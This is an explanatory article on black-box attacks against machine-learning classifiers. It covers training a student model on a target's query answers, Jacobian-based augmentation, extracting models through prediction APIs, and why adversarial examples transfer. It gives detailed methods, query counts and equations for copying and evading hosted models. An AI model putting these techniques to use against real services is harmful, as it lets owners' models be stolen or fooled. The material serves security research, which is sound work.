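# Attacking a Black-Box Model Through a Student Trained on Its Outputs

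## The attack in outline and the ideas behind it

Anyone who can send inputs to a machine-learning model and see its answers can attack it, even if the model stays on a company's server. The attacker trains a second model on those answers and looks for inputs that the second model gets wrong. This search is fairly easy because the attacker can inspect every number in the second model. Many of the inputs it finds also fool the original model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* on a neural network hosted by the company MetaMind. They could see only the labels it returned. Their paper opens with two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, though a neural network classifies one as a yield sign.

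Call the model under attack the target and the copy the student (the papers of 2016 say "substitute"). The attack runs in four steps:

1. Query the target: send it inputs and record its answers.
2. Train a student on these pairs, treating the target's answers as correct.
3. Build adversarial examples on the student, meaning inputs with a small deliberate change that makes the student get them wrong.
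4. Submit the adversarial examples to the target.

In practice querying and training alternate, since a half-trained student can help to pick the next queries.

An attacker can also build adversarial examples without copying the target, by collecting and labeling their own data and training a model for the same task. A surrogate is any model that the attacker has full access to and uses to build attacks, and an independent surrogate is one trained without the target's outputs. If examples built on independent surrogates fool the target as often as examples built on students, then copying saves the attacker some work on data but doesn't make the attack stronger.

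### Classifiers, boundaries and gradients

A classifier assigns an input to one class from a fixed list. The usual test case in this literature is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the classifier takes in 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white) and outputs one of ten digits. A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit, converts the logits into probabilities, and chooses the class with the highest probability. Each possible image is a point in a space with 784 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where the assigned class changes.

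The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an input $x$ whose correct class is $y$. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep $\theta$ fixed and take the gradient with respect to $x$, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Changing the pixels to raise the loss moves the image towards the decision boundary and, with a large enough step, usually over it.

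### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. For an image $x$ and a wrong class $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixels, and the last condition ensures that the result is a valid image. This problem generally has no exact solution for neural networks, so they approximated one with a standard optimiser. The method worked on every network and image they tried. In one test, they altered a set of photographs too slightly for a person to notice, and AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, classified every one as an ostrich.

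On MNIST, adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier was still right 51% of the time. So these networks tolerate large changes in most directions but are sensitive to small changes in a few directions that random sampling will almost never find.

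Solving an optimisation problem for every image is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. This $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the most that any one pixel may change.

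Goodfellow and his coauthors proposed that such a crude step works because neural networks are close enough to linear for many small pixel changes to add up to a large change in the output. A linear model computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $w^\top x$. If every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is now the number of pixels and $m$ the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the sum grows by $7.84m$, about as much as if eight typical pixels had gone from black to white, yet nobody would see a change of 0.01 in each pixel.

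The method works. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, one type of neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, which is easily visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are practically either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits. The explanation for why the method works is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found that an image and its adversarial version do not lie in the same linear region of the network. The network was also *less* linear along the adversarial direction than along random ones. Attackers can use the formula without settling this dispute, but it matters for explaining why one model's adversarial examples should work on another.

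Stronger attacks take many small steps of the same kind and bring the image back within the budget after each step. All of these attacks need $\nabla_x J$, and computing it exactly requires the model's parameters.

### What the attacker can see

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Attacks through a student depend mostly on what the black-box model returns for each query.

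| Access | What the attacker gets | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full access ("white-box") | Architecture and parameters | Compute exact gradients; a student is unnecessary |
| Probabilities | The probability of every class, for each query | Train a student on soft labels, or estimate gradients through many queries |
| Hard labels | The name of the likeliest class, for each query | Train a student on hard labels |
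| No queries | Nothing before the final submission | Use an independent surrogate |

An attacker who gets probabilities can estimate a gradient without a student by changing one pixel value slightly, measuring how far the probabilities move, and repeating this for every pixel value. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a single gradient takes 120,001 queries for a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, which consists of 120,000 numbers. By the same arithmetic, an MNIST digit takes 785. Papernot and colleagues trained an entire student on 800 queries in one of their attacks, using only labels. Other methods can estimate a gradient with fewer queries, but a student, once trained, supplies gradients for any number of images without further queries.

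Some services return only the few most likely classes and their scores, which is more information than a single label but less than the full set of probabilities. This case is common in practice, but *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, found just one attack designed for it.

The 2016 attack deliberately used only hard labels. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, but Papernot and colleagues discarded them, reasoning that real attackers see labels more often than probabilities. They acknowledged that this makes the attacker weaker, since a label carries less information about what the model has learned.

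### Soft labels and knowledge distillation

How much less is easiest to see from knowledge distillation, a technique that had nothing to do with attacks. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to cut the cost of running large models. They trained a large network, or a whole group of networks, and then trained a small one to reproduce its outputs. The function that turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$ is the softmax, and they gave it an adjustable temperature $T$:

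$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Models normally run at temperature $T = 1$. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, which makes the small ones easier for a student to learn from.

A hypothetical classifier has three classes: car, truck and carrot. It gives one photograph the logits 6, 2 and −2, and another 3, 2.8 and −2.

| | Hard label | Car / truck / carrot at $T=1$ | Car / truck / carrot at $T=4$ |
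|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | car | 98.17% / 1.80% / 0.03% | 66.5% / 24.5% / 9.0% |
| Photograph B | car | 54.78% / 44.85% / 0.37% | 44.7% / 42.5% / 12.8% |

The two photographs have the same hard label, but their soft labels show that B is almost on the boundary between car and truck and A is not. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives this as a reason why distillation works, because high probabilities for several classes suggest that an input is near a boundary. This information is very useful to an attacker who wants to copy the boundary and then cross it. The soft labels also show which boundary is near. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good model will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will still do so far more often than it will mistake the BMW for a carrot.

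The temperature matters because at $T = 1$ the carrot's probability of 0.03% has almost no effect on the student's training, whereas at $T = 4$ it rises to 9%. An attacker who receives the full probabilities can apply a temperature afterwards by taking their logarithms, dividing by $T$ and running the softmax again. This works because the logarithm of each probability is the logit plus a constant that all classes share. It isn't possible with hard labels, which don't include the probabilities.

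If the correct labels $y$ are also available, Hinton and colleagues train the student on a weighted average of two losses:

$$L = \alpha \, T^2 \, H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big), \qquad H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

Here $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the large model's and the student's probabilities at temperature $T$, and $q^{(1)}$ is the student's at temperature 1. The cross-entropy $H$ is smallest when the student's probabilities match the ones it is learning from. Results were generally best with much less weight on the correct labels than on the soft ones. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients from the soft labels, which shrink as $1/T^2$. Without it, changing the temperature would also shift the balance between the two terms. At very high temperatures, minimizing the soft term amounts to matching the large model's logits by least squares.

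On MNIST, a large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images, and a smaller one trained on the correct labels made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at temperature 20. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after a single number, its bias against answering "3", was adjusted. The adjustment was chosen using test performance, so the figure slightly overstates the student's accuracy. Even so, the student had learned what a 3 looks like almost entirely from the probabilities the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

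The attack of 2016 gives up nearly all of this. Its student gets hard labels and no temperature, and the attacker has no separate set of correct answers to mix in. If $\tilde{y}$ is the label that the target returned for $x$, the loss shrinks to

$$L = -\log q_{\tilde{y}}(x)$$

which is ordinary training with the target in the place of a human labeller. Under the definition of Hinton and his coauthors this would hardly count as distillation. It does under a broader one: *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis, uses the term for any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a convenient one, and points out that Hinton's group means something narrower. What makes a student convenient for an attacker is that its parameters are in plain view, and its size is beside the point.

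The attacker's goal also differs from that of Hinton's group, who wanted a student that gets the answers right. An attacker wants a student that agrees with the target even when the target is wrong, so if the target takes a certain 7 for a 1, the student should too. The share of inputs on which the two agree is called the student's fidelity. Papernot and colleagues say they designed their training method to approximate the target's decision boundaries, not to maximise accuracy. They also make up for some of what hard labels hide by choosing their queries carefully, since many labels from around a boundary can together show where it lies.

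### Two things called transfer

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a follow-up from May of that year, draw a distinction in a footnote that deserves more room. *Knowledge transfer* means passing on what one model learned in training to another model. *Adversarial transferability* means that an input built to fool one model also fools another. For a model $f$ on which the attacker computes a change $\delta_x$ to each input $x$, and a second model $f'$, they write the latter as a count over a set of inputs $X$:

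$$\Omega_X(f, f') = \big|\{x \in X : f'(x) \neq f'(x + \delta_x)\}\big|$$

This is the number of inputs on which the second model changes its answer. The experiments instead report the transfer rate, which is the share of adversarial examples that the second model gets wrong. That share includes images the model would have gotten wrong without any attack.

Training the student is knowledge transfer, as the same paper notes later. The attacker then submits the student's adversarial examples to the target, which relies on adversarial transferability. In their first paper, Papernot and colleagues roughly claimed that the first leads to the second, so that a student that copies the target's knowledge also copies its weaknesses. They explained the attack's success by the similar decision boundaries of student and target. They also gave a more modest reason for training on the target's answers,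 which is that it spares the attacker the expense of labelling a large dataset. That could be the only benefit of using the target's answers, and the attack would still work.

Adversarial transferability does not require knowledge transfer. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on the correct MNIST labels, one with 100 units in each of its two hidden layers and one with 200. Neither was trained on the other's outputs. Adversarial examples built on the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and those built on the smaller fooled the larger 6.6% of the time, while random noise of greater size fooled neither. Examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data. These rates are low, but the method looks for the smallest change that fools the network it is attacking, so its examples lie just past that network's decision boundary, with little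 margin for differences in another network's boundary. Training on the target's outputs can therefore be credited with improving transfer only if the student's examples fool the target more often than those from an independently trained surrogate with the same budget.

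## Training a student on the target's answers

An attacker with unlimited queries could copy any classifier by querying it on every possible input. But MNIST images with 256 shades of grey per pixel allow $256^{784}$ inputs, so in practice the attacker picks a few thousand and hopes that a student trained on the answers will match the target on the rest. Random inputs don't work, at least for images. Papernot and colleagues tried to train students on Gaussian noise, meaning images with randomly drawn pixel values, and the students failed to learn. They thought this was probably because noise doesn't represent the inputs the task is about.

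### The algorithm of February 2016

Their solution starts from a few real examples and grows the rest of the training set out of them:

1. Collect a small seed set $S_0$ of typical inputs. For digits, ten images each of 0 to 9 will do.
2. Choose an architecture for the student.
3. Send the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the student from scratch on all the labelled inputs.
5. Make a new input out of each one in the set, add the new ones to the set, and return to step 3.

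The fifth step, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, is the original part:

$$S_{\rho+1} = \big\{x + \lambda \, \operatorname{sign}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho\big\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here $\rho$ counts the rounds, $F$ is the student and $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the target's label for $x$. The Jacobian $J_F(x)$ is a table of derivatives with one row per class and one column per pixel. Each entry gives how fast the student's probability for that class changes as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker takes the row for the target's label, keeps only the signs, and moves each pixel by $\lambda = 0.1$ in the direction of its sign. If the target labeled an image a 7, for example, each pixel moves in the direction that raises the student's probability for 7. The target then labels the new image, and the attacker trains the student on the result. The attacker computes every derivative from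 the student and so needs only labels from the target.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the student needs more examples in the directions where its output changes fastest. The rule is also closely related to the fast gradient sign method. The loss for the label 7 is $-\log$ of the student's probability for 7, so its gradient has the opposite signs to the Jacobian row. With a positive $\lambda$, the rule moves inputs deeper into the region that the student assigns to the target's label. With a negative $\lambda$, it produces adversarial examples for the student, with a perturbation budget of 0.1.

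The seeds need not come from the target's training data. Papernot and colleagues trained one student from 100 digits they had written by hand on a laptop trackpad. Its accuracy on MNIST rose from 18.70% with the seeds alone to 67.00% after six rounds of augmentation. Another student started from 150 MNIST test images and improved from 24.86% to 81.20%. Both are poor digit classifiers, but they were trained only to help attack the target.

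They also concluded that the choice of architecture has a limited effect on the attack, though their figures leave some room for doubt. Against a target trained on their own machine, with a perturbation budget of 0.4, a student with the target's architecture had a transfer rate of 75.74%, while eight students with other architectures ranged from 43.48% to 65.95%. Removing all the convolutional layers, which look for local patterns in an image, lowered the rate the most. The gap narrowed at larger budgets, where the other architectures levelled off between 72% and 80%.

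Changing the step size $\lambda$ moved the student's accuracy by no more than 3%. But tripling $\lambda$ to 0.3 cut the transfer rate at a budget of 0.25 from 22.35% to 10.82%, a drop that an attacker who watched only the student's accuracy would have missed.

### Two refinements and the number of queries

Each round of augmentation doubles the set, so $n$ seeds cost $n \cdot 2^\rho$ queries after $\rho$ rounds. Ten rounds from 100 seeds take 102,400 labels, which is more than the 70,000 images in all of MNIST. In their follow-up of May 2016, Papernot and colleagues limited this growth with reservoir sampling, a way to draw a fixed number of items from a list of any length so that each item has the same chance of selection. The first $\sigma$ rounds run as before. After that, the attacker augments only $\kappa$ randomly chosen inputs per round, and the total becomes

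$$n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$$

With $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, ten rounds cost $100 \cdot 2^3 + 400 \cdot 7 = 3{,}600$ queries.

| Rounds of augmentation | Queries, basic method | Queries with reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 800 | 800 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,600 |

The other refinement flips the sign of the step every $\tau$ rounds:

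$$\lambda_\rho = \lambda \cdot (-1)^{\lfloor \rho/\tau \rfloor}$$

With $\tau = 3$, the inputs move one way for three rounds and the other way for the next three. Papernot and colleagues suggested that this helps because repeated steps in one direction carry pixels outside the valid range. Ten steps of 0.1 would take a pixel from black to white, and the attacker has to clip values past either end. The link to the fast gradient sign method suggests that alternating may also help for a reason they don't mention. Only the rounds with a negative step query the target on inputs that push against the student's current answer, where the student's boundary is most likely to need correcting.

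### Which targets a student can match

To see how far this works, Papernot and colleagues trained students on five kinds of MNIST classifier and measured their fidelity on the test images. Besides a neural network, the targets were:

- logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels per class;
- a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by flat boundaries with the widest possible margin;
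- a decision tree, which compares one pixel at a time with a threshold;
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the most similar training images and copies their label.

| Student | Network | Logistic regression | SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, basic method | 78.01% | 82.17% | 79.68% | 62.75% | 81.83% |
| Network, alternating step | 89.28% | 89.16% | 83.79% | 61.10% | 85.67% |
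| Network, alternating step and sampling | 82.90% | 83.33% | 77.22% | 48.62% | 82.46% |
| Logistic regression, basic method | 64.93% | 72.00% | 71.56% | 38.44% | 70.74% |
| Logistic regression, alternating step | 69.20% | 84.01% | 82.19% | 34.14% | 71.02% |
| Logistic regression, alternating step and sampling | 67.85% | 78.94% | 79.20% | 41.93% | 70.92% |

The alternating step raised fidelity against every target except the tree, and sampling then reduced that gain somewhat. With both refinements, a network student needed about one twenty-eighth as many queries as the basic method. Its fidelity was lower than the basic method's against the SVM and the tree, and higher against the other three targets. Logistic regression students were mostly worse copies, but they trained faster and stopped improving after three or four rounds, which took 800 to 1,600 queries.

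No student did well against the decision tree. Papernot and colleagues suggested that this is because a tree's output jumps at each threshold and is flat in between, so it isn't differentiable. That can't be the whole explanation, since a nearest-neighbour classifier isn't differentiable either and a neural network student matched over 80% of its labels. A tree may be harder because its output can depend on a single pixel, while the augmentation rule changes all 784 pixels at once.

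SVMs made poor students overall. Papernot and colleagues used a separate rule for them, which moves each input towards the boundary of its class. One SVM student matched 79.80% of another SVM's labels, but just under 12% of the labels from the network and the logistic regression. Guessing among ten digits would match about 10%.

### Solving for the parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that an attacker can copy simple models almost exactly if the target returns probabilities. They wanted a duplicate of the model, which could, for instance, let the owner's customers avoid paying for each query. They named evasion as another use.

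The easiest target is logistic regression with two classes. It has a weight for each of $d$ input fields, plus a constant $\beta$, and returns the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

Every answer is therefore a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ suitably chosen queries determine the model. For a hypothetical target with two fields, three queries are enough. The target returns 0.500 for the input $(0,0)$, which gives $\beta = 0$. It returns 0.881 for $(1,0)$, which gives $w_1 = 2$, and 0.269 for $(0,1)$, which gives $w_2 = -1$. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy the real models they attacked, and the copies agreed with the targets on every input tested.

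With more classes, the equations are no longer linear, but a standard optimiser can solve them. One five-class regression had 530 unknown parameters, and 530 queries recovered a model that matched it on all tested inputs. Neural networks are harder because the optimiser can settle on a model that fits the answers but differs from the target. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries gave 98.17% fidelity on test data and 11,125 gave 99.96%. Solving the equations here means adjusting a network of the same shape by gradient descent until its probabilities match the target's, which is hard to distinguish from training a student on soft labels.

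Decision trees need a different method, which Tramèr and colleagues called path finding. A tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no tests to an endpoint called a leaf. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label and confidence score, so if scores differ between leaves, the attacker can use them to tell the leaves apart. Suppose an input with size 50 and colour red gets a certain score. The attacker tries sizes 0 and 100, gets different scores, and repeatedly halves the intervals between those sizes and 50 to find that the score changes at 40 and at 60. Trying the other colours shows whether colour matters too. The attacker then knows the conditions for reaching that leaf, and can explore other leaves by starting from inputs that returned new scores.

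An attack on BigML, a service that hosted such trees, recovered a tree with 26 leaves exactly in 1,722 queries. BigML also accepted inputs with missing fields and returned the output of the node where a missing field stopped the search. This let the attacker work down from the top of the tree and cut the number of queries to 1,150. The method struggles when many leaves share a tag. One tree with 193 leaves had only 28 distinct tags, and a copy made without using missing fields agreed with it on 92.45% of test data.

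So decision trees, which students copied worst from labels, can be easy to copy when scores are available. But Tramèr and colleagues tested trees with at most 46 input fields, whereas an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and they did not try to extract trees from labels alone.

Attacks needed more queries when the target returned only labels. Against two-class linear models, an older method that searches along lines for points on the decision boundary needed about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as equation solving, which uses the target's probabilities. In adaptive retraining, the attacker trains a student, queries the target on the points where the student is least certain, and trains again. This reached 99% fidelity with 827 queries on average. Against small neural networks, it reached 99.16% with 108,200 queries. Rounding the probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened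 equation solving, but the attack still did far better than any that used only labels.

Choosing queries cleverly gave little benefit over uniformly random ones on those networks, even though Gaussian noise failed on MNIST. The networks were much smaller than the MNIST models, with at most about a hundred input fields, and the attacker used a hundred queries per parameter. With so few dimensions and so many queries, random points can cover the relevant parts of the input space.

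Tramèr and colleagues measured fidelity both on test data and on points drawn uniformly from the input space. For multiclass regressions copied from labels, fidelity was higher on test data, probably because real examples tend to lie far from the decision boundary. High fidelity on ordinary inputs is therefore weaker evidence about the boundary, which an attacker wants to cross. But they noted that Papernot's group had accepted about 80% fidelity and found that enough for adversarial examples to transfer.

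### Later ways to choose queries

Papernot and colleagues tested their augmentation rule on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, and it needs seeds that resemble the target's usual inputs. Later researchers mostly took their queries from other sources. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers. About half queried the target with images unrelated to its task, a third with the same data the target's owner used, 27% with artificial images, and 18% with other images of the kinds of object the target classifies. Some papers tried several of these types of query.

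Unrelated photographs are free and plentiful, and a large number of them can train a student surprisingly well. The usual target in these experiments is a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. Oliynyk and colleagues report that Correia-Silva and colleagues trained a student on 3.4 million answers to unrelated images, and it reached 94.00% accuracy against the target's 95.30%. Their student trained on relevant images reached 90.00%, but this doesn't show that relevance is unimportant, because the relevant set contained only 269,000 images, less than a tenth as many.

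Students trained on unrelated images also do much better with the target's probabilities than with single labels. Atli and colleagues used 100,000 such images to copy a target that was 94.60% accurate, and the student reached 88.20% with probabilities but only 53.60% with labels. A photograph of a guitar has no correct class among aeroplanes and frogs, so its single label is close to arbitrary, but the full list of probabilities still shows how the target responds to its shapes and colours. All the reviewed papers that compared the two kinds of answer found that probabilities gave better students.

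Active learning uses a limited query budget on the inputs expected to improve the student most, often those for which its predictions are least certain. Tramèr's adaptive retraining is an early example. When Oliynyk and colleagues applied active learning to a pool of artificial images, fidelity rose by 3 to 5 percentage points at 10,000 queries. It sometimes fell at 1,000 or 5,000 queries, perhaps because the predictions of a student with so little training are a poor guide to which inputs are informative. They also tried adding the student's own adversarial examples to the queries, an approach related to the 2016 augmentation rule. This lowered fidelity at every budget for one of their three targets and had mixed effects for the other two.

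An attacker can also query the target with generated images instead of real ones. In most such attacks, the attacker runs a second network to produce the images, which takes many queries. Typical attacks on CIFAR-10 used between 8 and 30 million, or at least 160 for every image in the target's training set. Oliynyk and colleagues instead generated pictures of the ten classes with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. With active learning, 10,000 labels gave 78.55% fidelity against one of their targets. They call the attack data-free, but that is true only of the student's queries. Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge collection of real images, and the student started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The attack is still realistic, because both the generator and the weights are free to download.

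### What limits fidelity

In their main experiments, Oliynyk and colleagues tested what makes a target easy to copy. They trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers as targets. One was SimpleNet, a small network, and the other two were ResNet-34s, which are about four times larger. One ResNet-34 started from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers attacked each target in 180 ways, varying the student's architecture, the data, the query budget and the method of choosing queries. The targets returned only labels. The table shows results for students that had the same architecture as their target and were trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.

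| Target | Target's accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement when the target is right | Agreement when the target is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 90.61% | 94.83% | 43.57% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 93.50% | 98.44% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14% | 96.84% | 98.18% | 51.40% |

Fidelity rises with the target's accuracy and stays just below it. The last two columns explain why. If $a$ is the target's accuracy, $c$ the student's agreement with its correct answers and $w$ the agreement with its wrong ones, then

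$$\text{fidelity} = a\,c + (1-a)\,w$$

Students reproduce the target's correct answers well and its mistakes badly, so $c$ is near 1, $w$ is low, and fidelity is close to $a$. A more accurate target is easier to match because it makes fewer mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues describe the target's accuracy as a limiting factor, but fidelity exceeds $a$ whenever the student copies more mistakes than it misses correct answers. For example, a pretrained ResNet-34 student reached 91.95% fidelity against SimpleNet, whose accuracy was 91.76%.

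That student's own accuracy was 96.29%, so it was much more accurate than the model that labelled its data. By the formula above, it reproduced only about 19% of SimpleNet's mistakes. Two models with accuracies of 96.29% and 91.76% must give the same correct answer on at least 88.05% of inputs, so nearly all of the 91.95% match rate would occur without any copying. A high match rate on its own is therefore weak evidence that a student resembles its target more than an independent surrogate would. Shared mistakes are more informative, though two independent models will also share some, because certain images are hard for both.

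The choice of queries may partly explain why so few of the target's mistakes carried over. The 45,000 images appear to come from the target's own training set, where a network usually makes few errors, so the labels would have contained few mistakes to learn. Results for students trained on CINIC-10, a different collection with the same ten classes, fit this explanation. A ResNet-18 student trained with 45,000 CINIC-10 queries had lower fidelity to SimpleNet than one trained with CIFAR-10 queries (87.83% against 91.71%), yet the published figures imply that it shared about 43% of SimpleNet's mistakes, while the CIFAR-10 student shared about 23%. The two students aren't directly comparable, though, because the CINIC-10 student was less accurate, so more of its own errors would have coincided with the target's by chance.

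Three other factors stood out:

- **Architecture.** Copying the target's architecture was not always best. With 1,000 queries, the smaller ResNet-18 often beat ResNet-34, even against a ResNet-34 target. Oliynyk and colleagues advise fitting the student to the amount and difficulty of the data.
- **Pretraining.** With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries to SimpleNet, a pretrained ResNet-18 student reached 81.31% fidelity and a SimpleNet student trained from scratch 50.39%. Since all the ResNet students were pretrained and no SimpleNet student was, the experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture.
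- **Data.** For a ResNet-18 student copying the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, 45,000 queries gave 93.40% fidelity with CIFAR-10, 89.64% with CINIC-10 and 77.28% with generated images.

The attacker may also misjudge the student's fidelity, because they can only test it on data they have. In that last case, they would have overestimated it at 92.94% using held-out generated images. With CINIC-10, whose images are harder, they would have underestimated it, measuring 77.88% for a student whose fidelity on CIFAR-10 was 89.64%.

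### Why published results are hard to compare

These factors can shift fidelity by tens of percentage points, and published attacks differ in nearly all of them. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) sorted 47 papers on copying image classifiers by what the attacker knows: the kind of data, the form of the target's answers, and whether the student shares the target's architecture. Of the 24 resulting combinations, a quarter had no papers and none had more than 11. They argue that attacks can be compared fairly only within the same combination. Few of the papers stated their assumptions, and some stated assumptions that their experiments didn't test.

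Researchers define the terms for an attacker's data differently. Some use "original" data to mean any sample from the same distribution as the target's training data, while others mean only the training images themselves. "Data-free" can mean that the attacker never uses real data, or only that the student never trains on it. Researchers often don't report whether the student was pretrained. The query budget they report is usually the maximum they allowed, which can be far more than the attack needed.

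No measure of success appears in all 47 papers. Many report only the student's accuracy, which can't show whether it copied the target or just learned the task. Oliynyk and colleagues also left out papers that report only transfer rates, because those papers rarely report how well the student copies the target. Much of the research on building good copies is therefore separate from the research on using them to fool targets.

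Transfer rates are the hardest to compare because they depend on how the attacker builds the adversarial examples and how large a change they allow. Across 12 papers that reported them, the largest permitted change ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 on some version of the pixel scale. When Oliynyk and colleagues measured transfer with DeepFool, a method that looks for very small changes, the rates ranged from 0% to 16%. They attributed the low rates to the small changes and expected a stronger attack to give higher ones.

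## Why an input that fools the student often fools the target

The attacker uses the student to choose every pixel change, so the attack works only if the same changes move the input towards the target's decision boundary. How far they move it depends on how the gradients of the two models compare.

### A condition for transfer

Define a model's margin on an input as the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. The margin is positive as long as the model gets the input right. Write $M_T(x)$ for the target's margin, and $g_T$ and $g_S$ for the gradients of the target's and the student's margins with respect to the input. With a budget of $\varepsilon$ per pixel, the attacker lowers the student's margin fastest by moving every pixel against the sign of the student's gradient:

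$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(g_S)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method with the margin in place of the loss. If the target is roughly linear over such a short step, its margin becomes

$$M_T(x') \approx M_T(x) - \varepsilon \; g_T \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_S)$$

and the target gets the new input wrong when

$$\varepsilon \; g_T \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_S) > M_T(x)$$

The attacker cannot change $g_T$ or $M_T(x)$. They can only raise the budget or find a surrogate whose gradient signs match those of $g_T$ more closely. So if training on the target's answers makes this attack stronger, it must do so by improving that match.

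A hypothetical target has three input fields and a margin of $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$ plus a constant. Its student has a margin of $1.6x_1 - 1.2x_2 - 0.1x_3$ plus another constant. The student's coefficients have the right sign for the first two fields and the wrong sign for the third. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the attacker lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ and $x_3$.

| Where the attacker gets the signs | Change in the target's margin |
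|---|---|
| The target itself (full access) | −0.60 − 0.30 − 0.15 = −1.05 |
| The student | −0.60 − 0.30 + 0.15 = −0.75 |
| Random choice | 0 on average |

The attack therefore flips an input with a margin of 0.6 but not one with a margin of 0.9, though an attacker with full access could flip both. The mistake on the third field weakens the attack this much because the sign method ignores the size of the weights. The attacker moves that field by the full 0.3 even though the student's weight there is close to zero.

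With three fields, random signs would also flip the 0.6 input in two of the eight possible patterns. Such luck is very unlikely with hundreds of pixels. Suppose a target's gradient has 784 entries of equal size. An attacker with full access can lower the margin by 784 units, while random signs typically move it up or down by about 28 units ($\sqrt{784}$). A surrogate with 60% of the signs right gets about 470 pixels right and 314 wrong, which lowers the margin by about 157 units. This is only a fifth of the full effect, but more than five times what random signs typically do. A surrogate can therefore be a poor copy of the target and still be useful if the attacker has a large enough budget to make up the difference.

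### Measured agreement between gradients

In an appendix to their first paper, Papernot and colleagues tested whether the signs agree. They counted how often the loss gradients of a student and its target were both positive at each pixel of MNIST digits. They then compared this count with the count expected if the two models were unrelated, and added up the discrepancies in a chi-square score. The students scored between 61,403 and 88,813, compared with 596 for two sets of random signs.

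A chi-square score grows with the number of images, so even scores this large can come from a modest link. If positive and negative signs were equally common at every pixel, the students' scores on 10,000 images would mean the signs agree roughly 59% to 61% of the time at a typical pixel, compared with 50% by chance. By the arithmetic above, that is enough agreement for an input that fools the student to often fool the target.

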